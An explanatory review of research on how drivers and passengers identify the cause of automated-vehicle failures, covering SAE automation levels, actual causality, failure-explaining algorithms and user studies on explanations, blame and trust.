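# Identifying the fault after an automated-driving failure, with and without explanations

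## Faults, explanations and how diagnosis is measured

An automated vehicle uses software to steer, accelerate and brake for some or all of a trip. Sometimes it makes a visible mistake, such as hitting a barrier or stopping on an empty road. The person inside may then want to know what went wrong, to decide whether to switch the system back on and when to watch it more closely. An engineer can look for the cause in logs and simulations, but the occupant has only the view through the windscreen and whatever the vehicle displays or says, which may include an explanation of its behaviour. Researchers have tested whether such explanations help people find the true cause, and whether people believe false ones. Understanding these experiments requires some terms from vehicle engineering, software debugging and the theory of causation.

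### The levels of automation

SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines the levels of driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). The experiments on explanation concern Levels 2, 3 and 4.

At Level 2 the system handles steering and speed together, but the human is still the driver. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, which reproduces SAE's table of roles, lists the driver's duties: supervise the system, decide when to engage or disengage it, and take over the whole task immediately whenever required. The need to take over can arise with or without warning, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. Its example of a Level 2 feature is a motorway traffic-jam assistant.

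At Level 3 the system does all the driving within limited conditions. The human becomes a "fallback-ready user", who need not watch the road but must resume control when the automation signals that the driver is needed (a takeover request). At Level 4 the system also handles its own fallback, so nobody in the car has to respond. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reports that the 2021 edition had to clarify the border between Levels 3 and 4, partly because a Level 3 system may perform some fallback by itself.

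A level applies to the feature in use, so one car can change level during a trip. It also describes the role that the design gives the human, regardless of what the human does. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver under the standard.

Silent failures, which the automation does not announce, are a particular hazard for Level 2 drivers. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, consider them likely to be more common and more dangerous at Level 2 than announced failures, which most research has studied. A diagnosis will rarely arrive in time to help with the failure that prompted it, but it can help on later drives. A driver who knows that the car handles cyclists badly can be ready for the next cyclist. A Level 4 passenger cannot take over the driving, so a diagnosis mostly helps them make a complaint or decide whether to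 ride again.

### One braking decision

Suppose a car slows for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. Perception software combines data from cameras and lidar (a laser rangefinder) into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and places the pedestrian in the car's lane. The planner then chooses a path and a lower speed, and control software converts these into brake and steering commands. Lists of modules vary a little. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) includes localisation, which works out where the car is, and does not list prediction as a separate module.

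If the same car stops on an empty street, a passenger cannot tell from the stop alone which component caused it. Perception may have detected a pedestrian who was not there. The prediction module may have predicted that someone standing on the pavement would step off it. The planner may have received a correct picture of the scene and still scored stopping above driving on, or control may have braked harder than the plan required.

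Logs are of limited help because each module runs hundreds or thousands of times in a single test drive, and every output changes what the sensors pick up next. Shaw and colleagues identify this closed loop as a main obstacle to finding root causes. For example, a standard debugging method ranks pieces of code by how often they run in failing tests compared with passing ones. It works less well in a car, where nearly all the code runs in both, and it is hard to say which of a thousand calls to the planner was incorrect.

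Learned planners make diagnosis harder. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner, installed in a real car, that generates several candidate paths. A neural network scores each path by how closely it resembles human driving, and the car follows the one with the highest score. The network learned its scoring from 80 hours of expert driving, and it contains no written rule about parked vehicles that an engineer could find and correct. "The planner was at fault" may then be true but nearly useless to a driver, who needs to know whether parked cars or cyclists set the problem off. Some systems replace the whole pipeline with learned models, so there is no separate module to identify as faulty. Shaw and colleagues left these end-to-end systems out of their review, arguing that debugging them largely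 amounts to general neural-network analysis. For learned software, it is therefore often more useful to ask which feature of the scene the planner responded to than which component failed.

### Fault, failure and blame

A failure is what the vehicle visibly does wrong, and a fault is the defect in a component or decision that produced it. Faults and failures do not correspond one to one, as the empty street shows. A fault can also produce no visible failure, so judging by outcomes alone can miss it. In closed-course tests by Kenny and colleagues, the planner chose paths that would have hit a cyclist, but the car stopped safely every time because separate rule-based systems overruled the planner.

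Diagnosis is also different from blame. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, illustrates the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman is the only cause of the death and has a degree of responsibility of 1, while the other nine have 0. But each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame depends on what a person knew when acting. Halpern adds that in law, blame may depend on what the person should have known.

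The same reasoning applies when a Level 2 car hits a pedestrian whom its perception system missed while the driver was reading a message. The collision would not have happened if perception had worked or if the driver had looked up, so both failures are causes. How much blame the driver deserves depends on the duties of a Level 2 driver and on what the driver had reason to expect from the car, which inspecting the perception software cannot settle. A study that asks people who is to blame therefore measures a moral judgement, and their answers cannot be scored as correct or incorrect even when the experimenter knows exactly which component broke.

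### What the studies measure

Identification accuracy is the share of failures for which a person names the true cause. Few studies report it, since researchers need to know the true cause to measure it. The score depends on the form of the question, because someone guessing among four components will be right a quarter of the time.

Felt understanding is a person's own rating of how well they understood what happened. Nobody checks it against the true cause, so a driver who is wrongly certain that low sun blinded the camera can still give the top rating.

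Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a paper about language models, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) take this distinction from decades of research on automation in general. They describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, based on good expectations of what another party will do. Reliance does not change in step with trust, because people also rely on systems to save time or effort; a tired driver, for example, may leave on a system they do not trust.

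Over-reliance, in the definition that Ibrahim and colleagues adopt, is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to a system when one should not. In a car that covers two behaviours which are easy to run together:

- Over-reliance on the vehicle means leaving control to the automation, or obeying it, when it is wrong.
- Over-reliance on the explanation means accepting the stated cause of a failure when it is false.

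A driver can over-rely on the explanation without over-relying on the vehicle, and vice versa. Suppose the planner causes a bad stop, but the car's display wrongly shows a dirty sensor as the cause. A driver who takes back the wheel but repeats that explanation to the garage has over-relied only on the explanation. Over-reliance on the vehicle alone occurs when a driver dismisses every message and keeps the automation running through a junction it cannot handle. Either error can also lead to the other. For example, a driver who believes a false but reassuring explanation ("the sun was low") may re-engage a system that will fail again after dark.

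Under-reliance, the opposite error, means refusing good help. If every trial in an experiment contains a failure, an explanation that merely makes people nervous will produce more takeovers and look like an improvement. Experiments therefore also need trials in which the automation works, to show whether people have become more discerning or just more suspicious.

A simulator study by Wang and colleagues shows that the best display can depend on which outcome is measured. Its 48 drivers each experienced six silent failures. One group saw no added display, one saw boxes around the objects the system had detected, one saw the system's planned path, and one saw both. The researchers measured takeover performance, self-reported awareness of the situation, perceived safety and trust, and they recorded brain and muscle activity. Showing detected objects improved awareness most, whereas showing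 the planned path improved trust most. The study did not score diagnosis, although the combined display was well suited to it. For example, a planned path running through a pedestrian with no box around them suggests a perception fault.

Explanations vary in content and timing. A "what" explanation states the action the vehicle is taking ("braking"), and a "why" explanation states the reason for it ("pedestrian ahead"). Wang and colleagues gave drivers a continuous preview of what the system was about to do, whereas other explanations come after the event.

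For diagnosis, the most important property of an explanation is faithfulness, which means that it reports what actually drove the system's decision. A language model given footage of a stop may write a plausible reason that has no connection to the planner's computation. Kenny and colleagues tried to build faithfulness into their modified planner. Its last step scores each path using only a set of named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and the driver sees those same concepts. A faithful explanation can still be wrong about the road. If the software detects a vehicle that does not exist and the car stops for it, "stopping for a vehicle" is a faithful explanation, and a passenger who believes it will look around for the vehicle. To identify the fault, the passenger has to combine the explanation with seeing that the lane is empty.

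### Fixing the true cause

Identification accuracy needs an answer key, and there are three main ways to get one.

Experimenters can plant the fault, so that they know the cause for certain. Wang and colleagues did this by leaving out the box that should have surrounded a hazard, or by drawing a planned path that ran into the hazard. Planted faults are less realistic, however, because they tend to be single and clear-cut, and faults in deployed software may not be.

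Alternatively, an investigator can change the scene and repeat the run. When Kenny and colleagues' car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, they removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place again. Such a result is strong evidence against the suspected cause but weaker evidence for any particular alternative, because anything else that stayed the same in both runs could still be responsible.

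The third way hands the repetition to an algorithm, which searches a recorded failure for its "actual cause". That phrase has a technical meaning.

### Actual causality

Claims of actual causality are about the causes of one event, unlike general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) introduces the idea with an example close to "the faulty brakes caused this accident, not the rain or the driver's drunkenness". The familiar test for such claims is the lawyer's "but-for" test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test fails when a second cause would have produced B if A had not.

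In an invented example, a car on an empty road has two independent faults. Its camera software reports a stopped vehicle that is not there, and the planner brakes to a stop. Its radar software also misclassifies a metal drain cover as an obstacle, but the radar triggers the emergency brake only if the planner has not already braked. Without the camera's false report, the car would still have stopped, because the emergency brake would have fired. The but-for test therefore wrongly implies that the camera fault did not cause the stop.

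Halpern's definition represents the situation as variables linked by equations. Let $C=1$ if the camera gives its false report and $R=1$ if the radar gives its own false report. The planner brakes ($P=1$) exactly when the camera reports a vehicle, so $P=C$. The emergency brake fires ($E=1$) when $R=1$ and $P=0$. The car stops ($S=1$) if either $P=1$ or $E=1$. In the actual case, $C=1$, $R=1$, $P=1$, $E=0$ and $S=1$.

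A set of facts $\vec{X}=\vec{x}$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ under three conditions. Both the facts and the outcome must really have occurred. No smaller part of $\vec{X}$ may do the job by itself. The remaining condition carries the weight. Give $\vec{X}$ some other setting $\vec{x}'$, freeze a chosen set of variables $\vec{W}$ (possibly none) at the values they really had, and solve the equations again with the background circumstances unchanged. Let $O(\vec{x}',\vec{W})$ be 1 if $\varphi$ still occurs and 0 if it does not. The condition is then

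$$O(\vec{x}',\vec{W})=0\quad\text{for at least one choice of }\vec{x}'\text{ and }\vec{W}.$$

In words, changing $\vec{X}$ while holding $\vec{W}$ at its actual values prevents the outcome. In the example, $E$ is held at 0 because the emergency brake did not fire. If $C$ is then set to 0, the planner does not brake and the car drives on, so the camera's false report is an actual cause. If $R$ is set to 0 instead, the planner still brakes, whichever other variables are held at their actual values, so the radar fault, though real, did not cause this stop.

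Using the definition as an answer key raises two problems. The same calculation also makes the planner's braking ($P=1$) an actual cause, even though the planner responded properly to the report it received. Identifying a fault, rather than just a cause, requires a standard for what each component should have done, which the definition does not supply. The verdict also depends on the model, as Halpern's earlier paper stresses. If the example is rewritten without the planner and the emergency brake, so that the car simply stops if either sensor reports an obstacle, the two false reports become a cause only jointly, and the radar is now part of the cause. Halpern accepts this because it shifts the argument to which model describes the world better, but an experimenter has to settle that argument before marking people's answers.

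Driving also poses a problem for the definition because changing an early decision in a chain changes the circumstances of all the later ones. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) proposes a new definition partly for that reason. Researchers are still revising the theory, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several refinements since Halpern's, including a 2025 extension by Beckers to models that include chance.

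### Algorithms that explain failures

Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, applied this framework to car crashes. In their test case, a neural network steers a simulated car along a track with round obstacles. After a crash, their algorithm removes some of the obstacles and reruns the simulation to check whether the same crash recurs, rather than searching a log. It returns a "sufficient explanation", a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track.

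The method needs two more rules to keep its explanations sensible. First, an explanation may contain only obstacles that the car's sensors detected, because otherwise it could include an obstacle beyond the crash site. Second, the new run must end in the same crash, defined as a collision with the same obstacle. In one illustration, the car still crashes after an obstacle is removed, but somewhere else, so the remaining obstacles do not explain the original crash.

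Exhaustively testing every subset of obstacles is slow, taking a median of 1,152 simulation runs for crashes with 15 obstacles. A faster version first samples random removals to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility (higher when fewer other changes are needed before that obstacle determines whether the crash happens). It then tests the most responsible obstacles first and removes any unnecessary ones from the result. With 200 sampling runs, it needed a median of 399 runs in total, and its explanations were as small as those from the exhaustive search in all 32 crashes. On tracks with only six obstacles, sampling added more runs than it saved.

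*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, defines a "necessary explanation" as a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene prevents the crash. In its worked example, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are together sufficient to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 does not prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain, but removing both 1 and 3 does. An engineer needs a sufficient set to reproduce the failure and a necessary set to avoid it.

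This makes human diagnoses harder to score. Two people who name different sufficient sets are both right, but a mark scheme that accepts only one answer will score one of them as wrong. In both papers, the causes are obstacles and the controller is a black box, so neither method can tell a perception fault from a planning fault.

Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, look for causes in the training history instead. Their simulated driving agent learned by trial and error, storing a value for each action in each situation, and the researchers logged every update. They can replay the log exactly while leaving out chosen "bad experiences", such as leaving the road or coming too close to a pedestrian. The ordinary agent completed the full route from 33 of 40 starting positions, while the agent replayed without the bad experiences from the last phase of training completed it from none.

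They then took 47 decisions made shortly before one of the altered agents failed, and asked why the ordinary agent would have acted differently. In 46 of them, deleting a small number of bad experiences (often just one), or cancelling their penalties, made the ordinary agent choose the failing action too. One explanation traces a preference for braking and steering left to training episode 435, in which accelerating straight ahead from the same situation had taken the car off the road.

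This explains why an agent avoids a mistake, which is not quite the same as diagnosing a mistake it made. The paper reports three further limits: each stage was trained only once, many of the choices were near ties that a small edit could reverse, and exact replay works only for an agent simple enough to keep its values in a table.

None of these three papers tested its explanations on people, so they don't show whether a driver who reads "obstacles 3, 5 and 6" understands the crash any better. Elimelech and colleagues counted simulation runs and obstacles. Yaacov and colleagues counted simulation runs over 15 track layouts in two simulators, and also measured how well their explanations guided a search for small changes that prevent the crash. Irfan and colleagues checked whether their edits changed the agent's choices and its driving. The methods could supply the correct answers for an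 experiment on human diagnosis, at least where the cause is an obstacle or a training episode.

### Why the average can mislead

People may over-rely on explanations even when a study with a sound answer key finds that explanations raise identification accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people identify 50% of faults unaided. A car then offers an explanation after each failure, and 80% of the explanations are right. People accept right and wrong explanations alike 90% of the time. When they reject one, they identify the fault as often as they did unaided.

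When the explanation is right, the 90% who accept it are correct, and so are half of the 10% who reject it, which makes 95%. When it is wrong, everyone who accepts it is wrong, and only half of the 10% who reject it are correct, which makes 5%. Over 100 failures, with one person diagnosing each:

| | Failures | Correct unaided | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation right | 80 | 40 | 76 |
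| Explanation wrong | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| All failures | 100 | 50 | 77 |

Average accuracy rises from 50% to 77%. On the failures that the car explains wrongly it falls from 50% to 5%.

If people diagnose faults with accuracy $u$ unaided, accept explanations at rate $a$, and a share $p$ of the explanations are right, their overall accuracy is $ap+(1-a)u$. This exceeds $u$ whenever $p$ exceeds $u$ and $a$ is above zero. Their accuracy on the wrongly explained failures is $(1-a)u$. With these numbers, accepting explanations more often therefore raises overall accuracy but lowers accuracy when the explanation is wrong.

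The example generously assumes that unaided people would do equally well on both kinds of failure. A car may well give wrong explanations for the obscure failures that people also find hard, and the drop would then start below 50%.

A study that shows only true explanations would record 95% accuracy with explanations against 50% without, and could not detect the problem, because it has no trials in which accepting the explanation is a mistake. Researchers who add false explanations also have to report the two kinds of trial separately, as some experiments on over-reliance do, rather than publish only the combined figure of 77%. If people still accepted 90% of the true explanations but only 30% of the false ones, their accuracy on the wrongly explained failures would be 35%. Their combined accuracy would be 83%, only six points higher than if they accepted true and false explanations equally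 often.

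## What people blame for a crash, with and without an explanation

People form some idea of what went wrong in a crash whether or not the car offers an explanation. In *Investigating Car Drivers’ Information Demand after Safety and Security Critical Incidents*, Gröber, Fassl and colleagues (2021) showed 60 people the same crash. Some then read that a hacker had caused it, some read that a sensor had failed, and the rest read no explanation. Participants described in their own words what had happened, so their answers show which causes come to mind. The researchers mainly wanted to know what information drivers demand after an incident, and they had no known cause to score the answers against.

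### The crash and the key

The researchers recruited car owners in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. None owned a partially automated car, and only 13 had driven or ridden in a car with automated driving features. The participants read a description of what amounts to a Level 2 car, then imagined driving it on a highway with the autopilot on, getting a text from their best friend and replying immediately.

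A 22-second dashcam video of a real crash then showed the car driving towards the end of a lane closed for construction and hitting ten barrels before the driver braked. Afterwards, one group read on the car's console that a hacker had temporarily taken control and steered into the barrels. Another group read that the front sensors had malfunctioned and not recognised the barrels. The third group saw no message.

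In the other, much less dramatic scenario, a driver presses the unlock button on a remote key, nothing happens, and a second press opens the car. People in the hacker group read that someone might have cloned the key. Thieves do use a similar trick, in which a radio device blocks and records the key's signal so that the thief can replay it later. People in the sensor group read that the key's battery was weak, and the third group again saw no message.

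All participants went through both scenarios, in random order. After each one they answered four open questions, starting with "What do you think happened in this scenario?" They also rated their satisfaction with the car, their trust in it, and how likely they were to buy such a car again, keep using it, warn others about it or sue the manufacturer. So the survey didn't measure how accurately participants identified the fault or how well they felt they understood it.

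To turn the free text into counts, two researchers labelled each answer with codes such as "technical malfunction" or "human failure". One of them drafted a list of codes from half of the answers. Both then coded the other half independently, compared results, revised the list and coded the first half. They kept a separate list for each combination of scenario and message. Their agreement ranged from 0.77 to 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was lowest for the crash with the sensor message.

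### The causes people named

Gröber and colleagues give conflicting group sizes. Their method description puts 19 people in the sensor group and 24 in the group without a message, but their results count 22 people in the sensor group who correctly attributed the crash to a sensor malfunction, which is impossible in a group of 19. In the appendix, the numbers of women and men add up to 24 for the sensor group and 19 for the group without a message, so the main text probably swaps the two figures. The appendix is also more credible because its totals of 23 women and 37 men add up to 60, whereas the main text gives 27 men, which leaves ten people missing.

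| After the crash | Sensor message | Hacker message | No message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size in the main text | 19 | 17 | 24 |
| Group size in the appendix | 24 | 17 | 19 |
| Named a technical malfunction | 22 | no count given | 15 |
| Held a hacker accountable | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Named the driver's inattention | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Named the limits of the autopilot | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The counts for the group without a message add up to 27, so some people named more than one cause, whichever group size is right.

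Based on the appendix's figures, 47% of the people who received no message named the driver's inattention, compared with 25% of those who read about the sensor and 29% of those who read about the hacker. A stated cause may have drawn attention away from the driver. But the researchers report no statistical test of this difference, and using the main text's group sizes, the first two percentages are closer, at 38% and 32%.

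People suggested a wider range of causes for the key problem. Without a message, 13 people suspected a weak battery, six thought they had pressed the button badly, and five thought the car was designed to need two presses. In the battery version, three people misread the message as being about an electric car, and the researchers excluded them. They report that everyone who understood the scenario blamed the key's battery, but this result was almost guaranteed because they had excluded the people who misunderstood the message.

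Across both scenarios, none of the 43 people who had not read about hacking suggested it. Either version of the group sizes gives this total. In a similar population, the true share who would suggest hacking without having read about it could still be as high as about 7%.

### Repeating a message is not diagnosis

With the sensor message, 22 of 24 people (92%) named a technical cause, compared with 15 of 19 (79%) without it. This difference of 13 percentage points does not show that the message improved diagnosis, because the 15 answers cannot be marked right or wrong. The story given to that group has no true cause. The owner wrote that in the real crash the driver had fallen asleep and the emergency braking had failed, but nobody established which component was at fault. The 22 people also gave a more specific answer by naming the sensor, while the 15 may have meant anything from a broken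 camera to a software error.

The 22 answers can be marked as right or wrong, but the participants had already been told the cause. In the survey, they read that they look at the console and "learn" what caused the crash, so the story presents the console's message as true. A participant who then writes that the sensor failed has shown only that they understood the text. To show that they could diagnose the fault, they would have to work it out from evidence, or at least have some reason to choose between the stated cause and another one.

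The footage gave them no such reason. Two groups watched the same 22-second video, one with a message blaming a hacker and the other with a message blaming a broken sensor, and most people in each group accepted the explanation they had read. A few compared the message with what they knew about cars. One participant objected that even if a hacker had taken over the steering, the collision warning should still have triggered the brakes. Another had assumed that only someone inside the car could override its systems in that way. Such reasoning could expose a false explanation, but the survey could not test whether it does, because every message was true in the scenario it described.

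The survey is more informative about the causes people do not consider. If a hacker really had steered the car into the barrels, none of the 43 people who had not read about hacking would have identified the cause, however closely they watched. An explanation might be the only way for a driver to find out. Still, it was reasonable for them not to mention hackers, because such attacks are rare and a broken sensor or a distracted driver is a much better guess. Gröber and colleagues argue that nobody should expect drivers to know every threat to a modern car.

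People who accepted a stated cause also did not always choose a sensible next step. After reading that a hacker had just steered their car into barrels, seven people said they would drive on manually, and only two said they would call the police or have the car towed. A driver who believes that message has good reason not to trust the steering wheel. In the cloned-key scenario, where the only danger was theft, 14 people said they would contact the police or the manufacturer. The researchers conclude that drivers in a critical situation need to be told what to do as well as what caused the problem.

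Participants' requests were mostly practical. In the crash scenario, 18 people wanted a warning before or during the collision. Only two asked how the car had reached its decision, and one of them had misunderstood what happened. However, the participants were not driving when they answered, and the car in the story had already stopped.

### Explaining a car by its purpose

Some participants thought the car's behavior served a purpose and did not see it as a failure. Five thought the key was meant to need two presses, and three of them took this for a security feature. After the crash, one person wrote that the autopilot had made the best decision available because staying in the lane was safer than swerving.

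*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studies this habit and compares several ways of explaining the same event. A teleological explanation gives the purpose of an action, such as "the car stopped to let the pedestrians cross." A mechanistic explanation gives what led up to it, such as "the car stopped because pedestrians were on the crossing." A counterfactual explanation describes how things could have gone differently, such as "without the pedestrians, the car would have driven on."

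In the first part of the experiment, 54 people each watched seven of 14 short animations of traffic seen from above. In one, a blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians. Participants knew where the blue car was heading. They described what it did and then wrote answers to prompts for each of the three kinds of explanation. Half read that it was a self-driving car, and the other half read only that it was a car.

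In the second part, 382 other people each rated 13 of the resulting explanations for a single animation. They rated how much each explanation concerned the car's goals, other traffic or the road layout, whether it was satisfying, complete and detailed enough, and whether it helped them decide when to trust the car. The quality score was the average of the ratings for satisfaction, completeness and detail.

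Answers to the teleological and mechanistic prompts scored slightly higher than answers to the counterfactual prompt, with coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10 and 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. The best predictor of both quality and trust was how much an explanation seemed to concern the car's goals, desires or intentions, whichever prompt had produced it. People also mentioned purposes without being prompted to. When asked only to describe the car's actions, they used phrases such as "in order to" or "to let" in 38% of answers. The count is rough because the list of phrases also included "have to", which doesn't always express a purpose.

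People who thought they were watching a self-driving car wrote explanations that were rated no differently from those by people who had read only "car", and both groups' explanations seemed to focus equally on goals. This result applies only to what the writers believed, because the rating questions always referred to a self-driving car. The experiment did not test whether readers want different explanations when they believe a human is driving.

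All 14 animations show ordinary driving without faults, and raters judged how good each explanation seemed while nobody scored whether it was true, so these results don't measure how well people diagnose faults. An explanation that gives the car's purpose can also hide a fault, because it describes what the car would be doing if it were working properly. For example, "It stopped to let someone cross" could be given whether the car stopped for a real pedestrian or for one it had falsely detected.

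People liked counterfactual explanations least, but these are the closest to how an investigator tests a suspected cause, as when Kenny and colleagues removed the traffic cone. The low ratings may partly reflect the prompt, which was worded to elicit changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, and such an answer need not explain why the car acted as it did. Gyevnar and colleagues review earlier studies of much simpler software, which found that people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with mechanistic ones and also became better at predicting what the software would do. A car that gave only the explanations people rate highly might therefore leave out the kind that most helps them find a fault.

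### Misreading a car that works

Drivers can also get the cause wrong when the car has no fault. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025) observed this on a public highway near Gothenburg in *Mind Over Matter*, a study supported by Volvo Cars. The 16 drivers all owned cars with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance from the car ahead. They drove a modified Volvo with a real Level 2 system and an imitation Level 3 system. A person hidden in the back drove whenever the "Level 3 system" was on, a method known as Wizard-of-Oz.

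Each driver received written information beforehand and detailed instructions in the car. These covered the driver's duties with each system and explained that the Level 3 system worked only on certain stretches of road. The drivers then spent about 45 minutes on the road, thinking aloud, and about 30 minutes in an interview. The researchers recorded errors in using the systems but did not ask anyone to diagnose a failure.

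The drivers made 64 errors. Thirty-seven, from only five drivers, were wrong or unnecessary actions, such as trying to switch on Level 3 where it was unavailable. Another 25, from eight drivers, involved confusion about which system was on or what it did. Some drivers kept steering and watching the road while Level 3 was active, and others let go of the wheel at Level 2. In the remaining two, drivers failed to respond correctly to a takeover request.

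Those two cases are the closest the study comes to a wrong diagnosis. The car was signaling the drivers to take back control by pressing buttons on the steering wheel. They assumed the signal was about where their hands were, so they moved their hands on the wheel instead.

The researchers used the video, the drivers' comments and the interviews to trace each error to one main misconception. They attributed 28 errors to misunderstanding what each system was for, 13 to habits from other cars, 12 to expectations that often came from the media, and 11 to trusting the automation in conditions it was not designed for. One driver wanted to use Level 3 in the city, despite the instructions, because they had read that it worked well there. Novakazi and colleagues acknowledge that these categories overlap, so the counts depend on their judgement about which misconception mattered most.

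Each driver also used two versions of the display, one with known ambiguities and one the researchers had redesigned to make the driver's responsibilities clearer. Drivers took about as many wrong or unnecessary actions with the old display (19) as with the new one (18), and they confused the systems with each other more often with the new one (15 cases against 10). The researchers take this as evidence that a better display cannot correct misconceptions by itself. However, the study was not designed to compare the displays, and so few drivers made so many of the errors that the counts cannot show which display is better.

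These drivers treated true information quite differently from the survey participants, most of whom repeated the cause they had read. This may be partly because owners of cars with cruise control have years of habits to overcome, unlike people reading a story about an imaginary car. The comparison is loose, because the drivers received general instructions before a drive, while the survey participants were told the cause of a single event. Even so, it is a reason to expect that a message about a fault would persuade fewer drivers on the road than it did online.

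### Blaming the driver

People readily decide who is to blame for a crash without knowing what went wrong in the car. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 licensed drivers and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five short stories in which a partially automated car drives well for a long time, encounters an unfamiliar situation and signals the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to take over, and the car crashes.

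The stories differ in what the driver was doing beforehand. In one, the driver is watching the road. In two, the driver is briefly distracted by looking for a podcast or wondering what to have for dinner. In the other two, the driver is meant to be distracted for minutes by reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday. In the printed paper, though, the holiday daydream also lasts "a few seconds", so the comparison between short and long distractions may be weaker than the researchers intended.

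Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how aware the driver was and how able to take control, and then how responsible the driver, the car and the manufacturer were for the accident. In the statistical model, the car's responsibility was about 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's was about 56 points lower. Participants held distracted drivers more responsible than the attentive driver. Their responsibility ratings did not differ significantly between drivers who chose to be distracted and drivers whose minds wandered.

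Participants recognised that distraction makes it harder to take over. The published coefficients imply an average ability rating of about 75 for the attentive driver and about 41 for the distracted ones. But drivers rated as less able were not rated as significantly less responsible (coefficient 0.07, 99% interval −0.07 to 0.23), and lower ability ratings did not shift responsibility to the car or the manufacturer.

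Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable. Research on supervising automation shows that people cannot stay alert for long when they have little to do, so in their view some of the responsibility should move to the automation or its manufacturer. Many participants commented instead that the driver had chosen to use the system and had accepted the duty to supervise it. That argument is fair for a driver who opens a news article, since they reduced their own ability to respond, but much less convincing for one whose mind drifts after a long uneventful drive. Participants blamed both about equally. The claim in the paper's full title that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid" such crashes rests on earlier research into driver attention, not on what the participants thought, since an ability rating of 41 out of 100 does not mean they believed the driver could not have avoided the crash.

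The ratings also combine blame with causation. Participants rated how responsible each party was for the accident, and the researchers deliberately left the question broad enough to cover causal, legal and moral responsibility as well as the duties of a role. A participant who rated the driver at 80 could therefore have been judging causes or duties, and neither judgment would identify the fault. The stories never explain why the car could not handle the situation, so participants had no basis for blaming perception rather than the planner.

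The survey about the barrels has the same ambiguity. One participant who received no message wrote of having "stopped paying attention in a situation where I should have been supervising", which both names a cause and accepts blame. Gröber and colleagues report that nine people in that group named inattention as a cause and nine held the driver accountable, but many of these may be the same people. Some of the drivers in Gothenburg accepted more responsibility. One felt responsible "100% of the time", even with Level 3 engaged, and others cited the law.

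News reports may reinforce the focus on drivers. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* covers reports from January 2015 to August 2025. Distracted driving appeared as a contributing factor in 28.7% of crashes involving cars with low levels of automation, compared with 9.8% of other crashes. Drivers of these cars may be distracted more often, or reporters may mention distraction more readily when a car was partly driving itself.

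An explanation from the car might change who gets the blame. After reading the car's message about the sensor, eight of 24 people blamed poor design and seven held the driver accountable. Without a message, three of 19 blamed poor design and nine held the driver accountable. The groups are too small to rely on, and the researchers did not test the difference. If the effect is real, a false message could also produce it, which matters because the manufacturer decides what the car displays. Of the 15 people who held the hacker accountable, five also blamed the driver and only one blamed the car's designers.

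## Messages after the car hands over or takes control

In driving simulators, unlike in the barrel survey, researchers have given people reasons for events they had just experienced, in which the car handed control back to them or took it from them. These drivers could compare the stated reason with what they had seen. However, the researchers mostly measured how well drivers felt they understood the event and how much they trusted the car. Many such events also involve no fault in the car.

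### Handovers without a fault

A Level 3 car requests a takeover when it is about to leave the conditions its designers intended it for. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, call this a system limitation. They contrast it with a malfunction, which is a sudden error in conditions the car should be able to handle. The user may have to act in either case, as Cortez, Large and Burnett note in *What Just Happened?*

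A car that cannot drive through roadworks is working correctly when it requests a takeover as it approaches them, so the driver has no fault to find. If the car makes the same request because its perception software has mistaken a row of parked lorries for roadworks, there is a fault, but the driver hears the same beep. Even researchers can find it hard to distinguish faults from correct operation. Kraus et al. list hazardous weather among the malfunctions, although a car that hands over in thick fog may be working as designed.

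A protective intervention, in which the car overrules the driver to prevent harm, need not involve a fault in the car either. If the car blocks a lane change because another vehicle is in the blind spot, the driver made the mistake.

When a car asks the driver to take over, the cause is often something outside the car, such as roadworks. Knowing that cause helps on later drives. But a driver who can name a trigger visible through the windscreen may still be unable to work out whether perception or the planner went wrong, which is much harder.

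A dip in drivers' trust ratings does not show whether they thought the car had broken or had reached its limits. In the first of two simulator experiments by Kraus et al., 31 people used a Level 3 system on a motorway while playing a game on a tablet. All of them experienced takeover requests, and one group also experienced a malfunction halfway through. Trust dipped after both kinds of event and recovered in both cases as the car drove on without errors.

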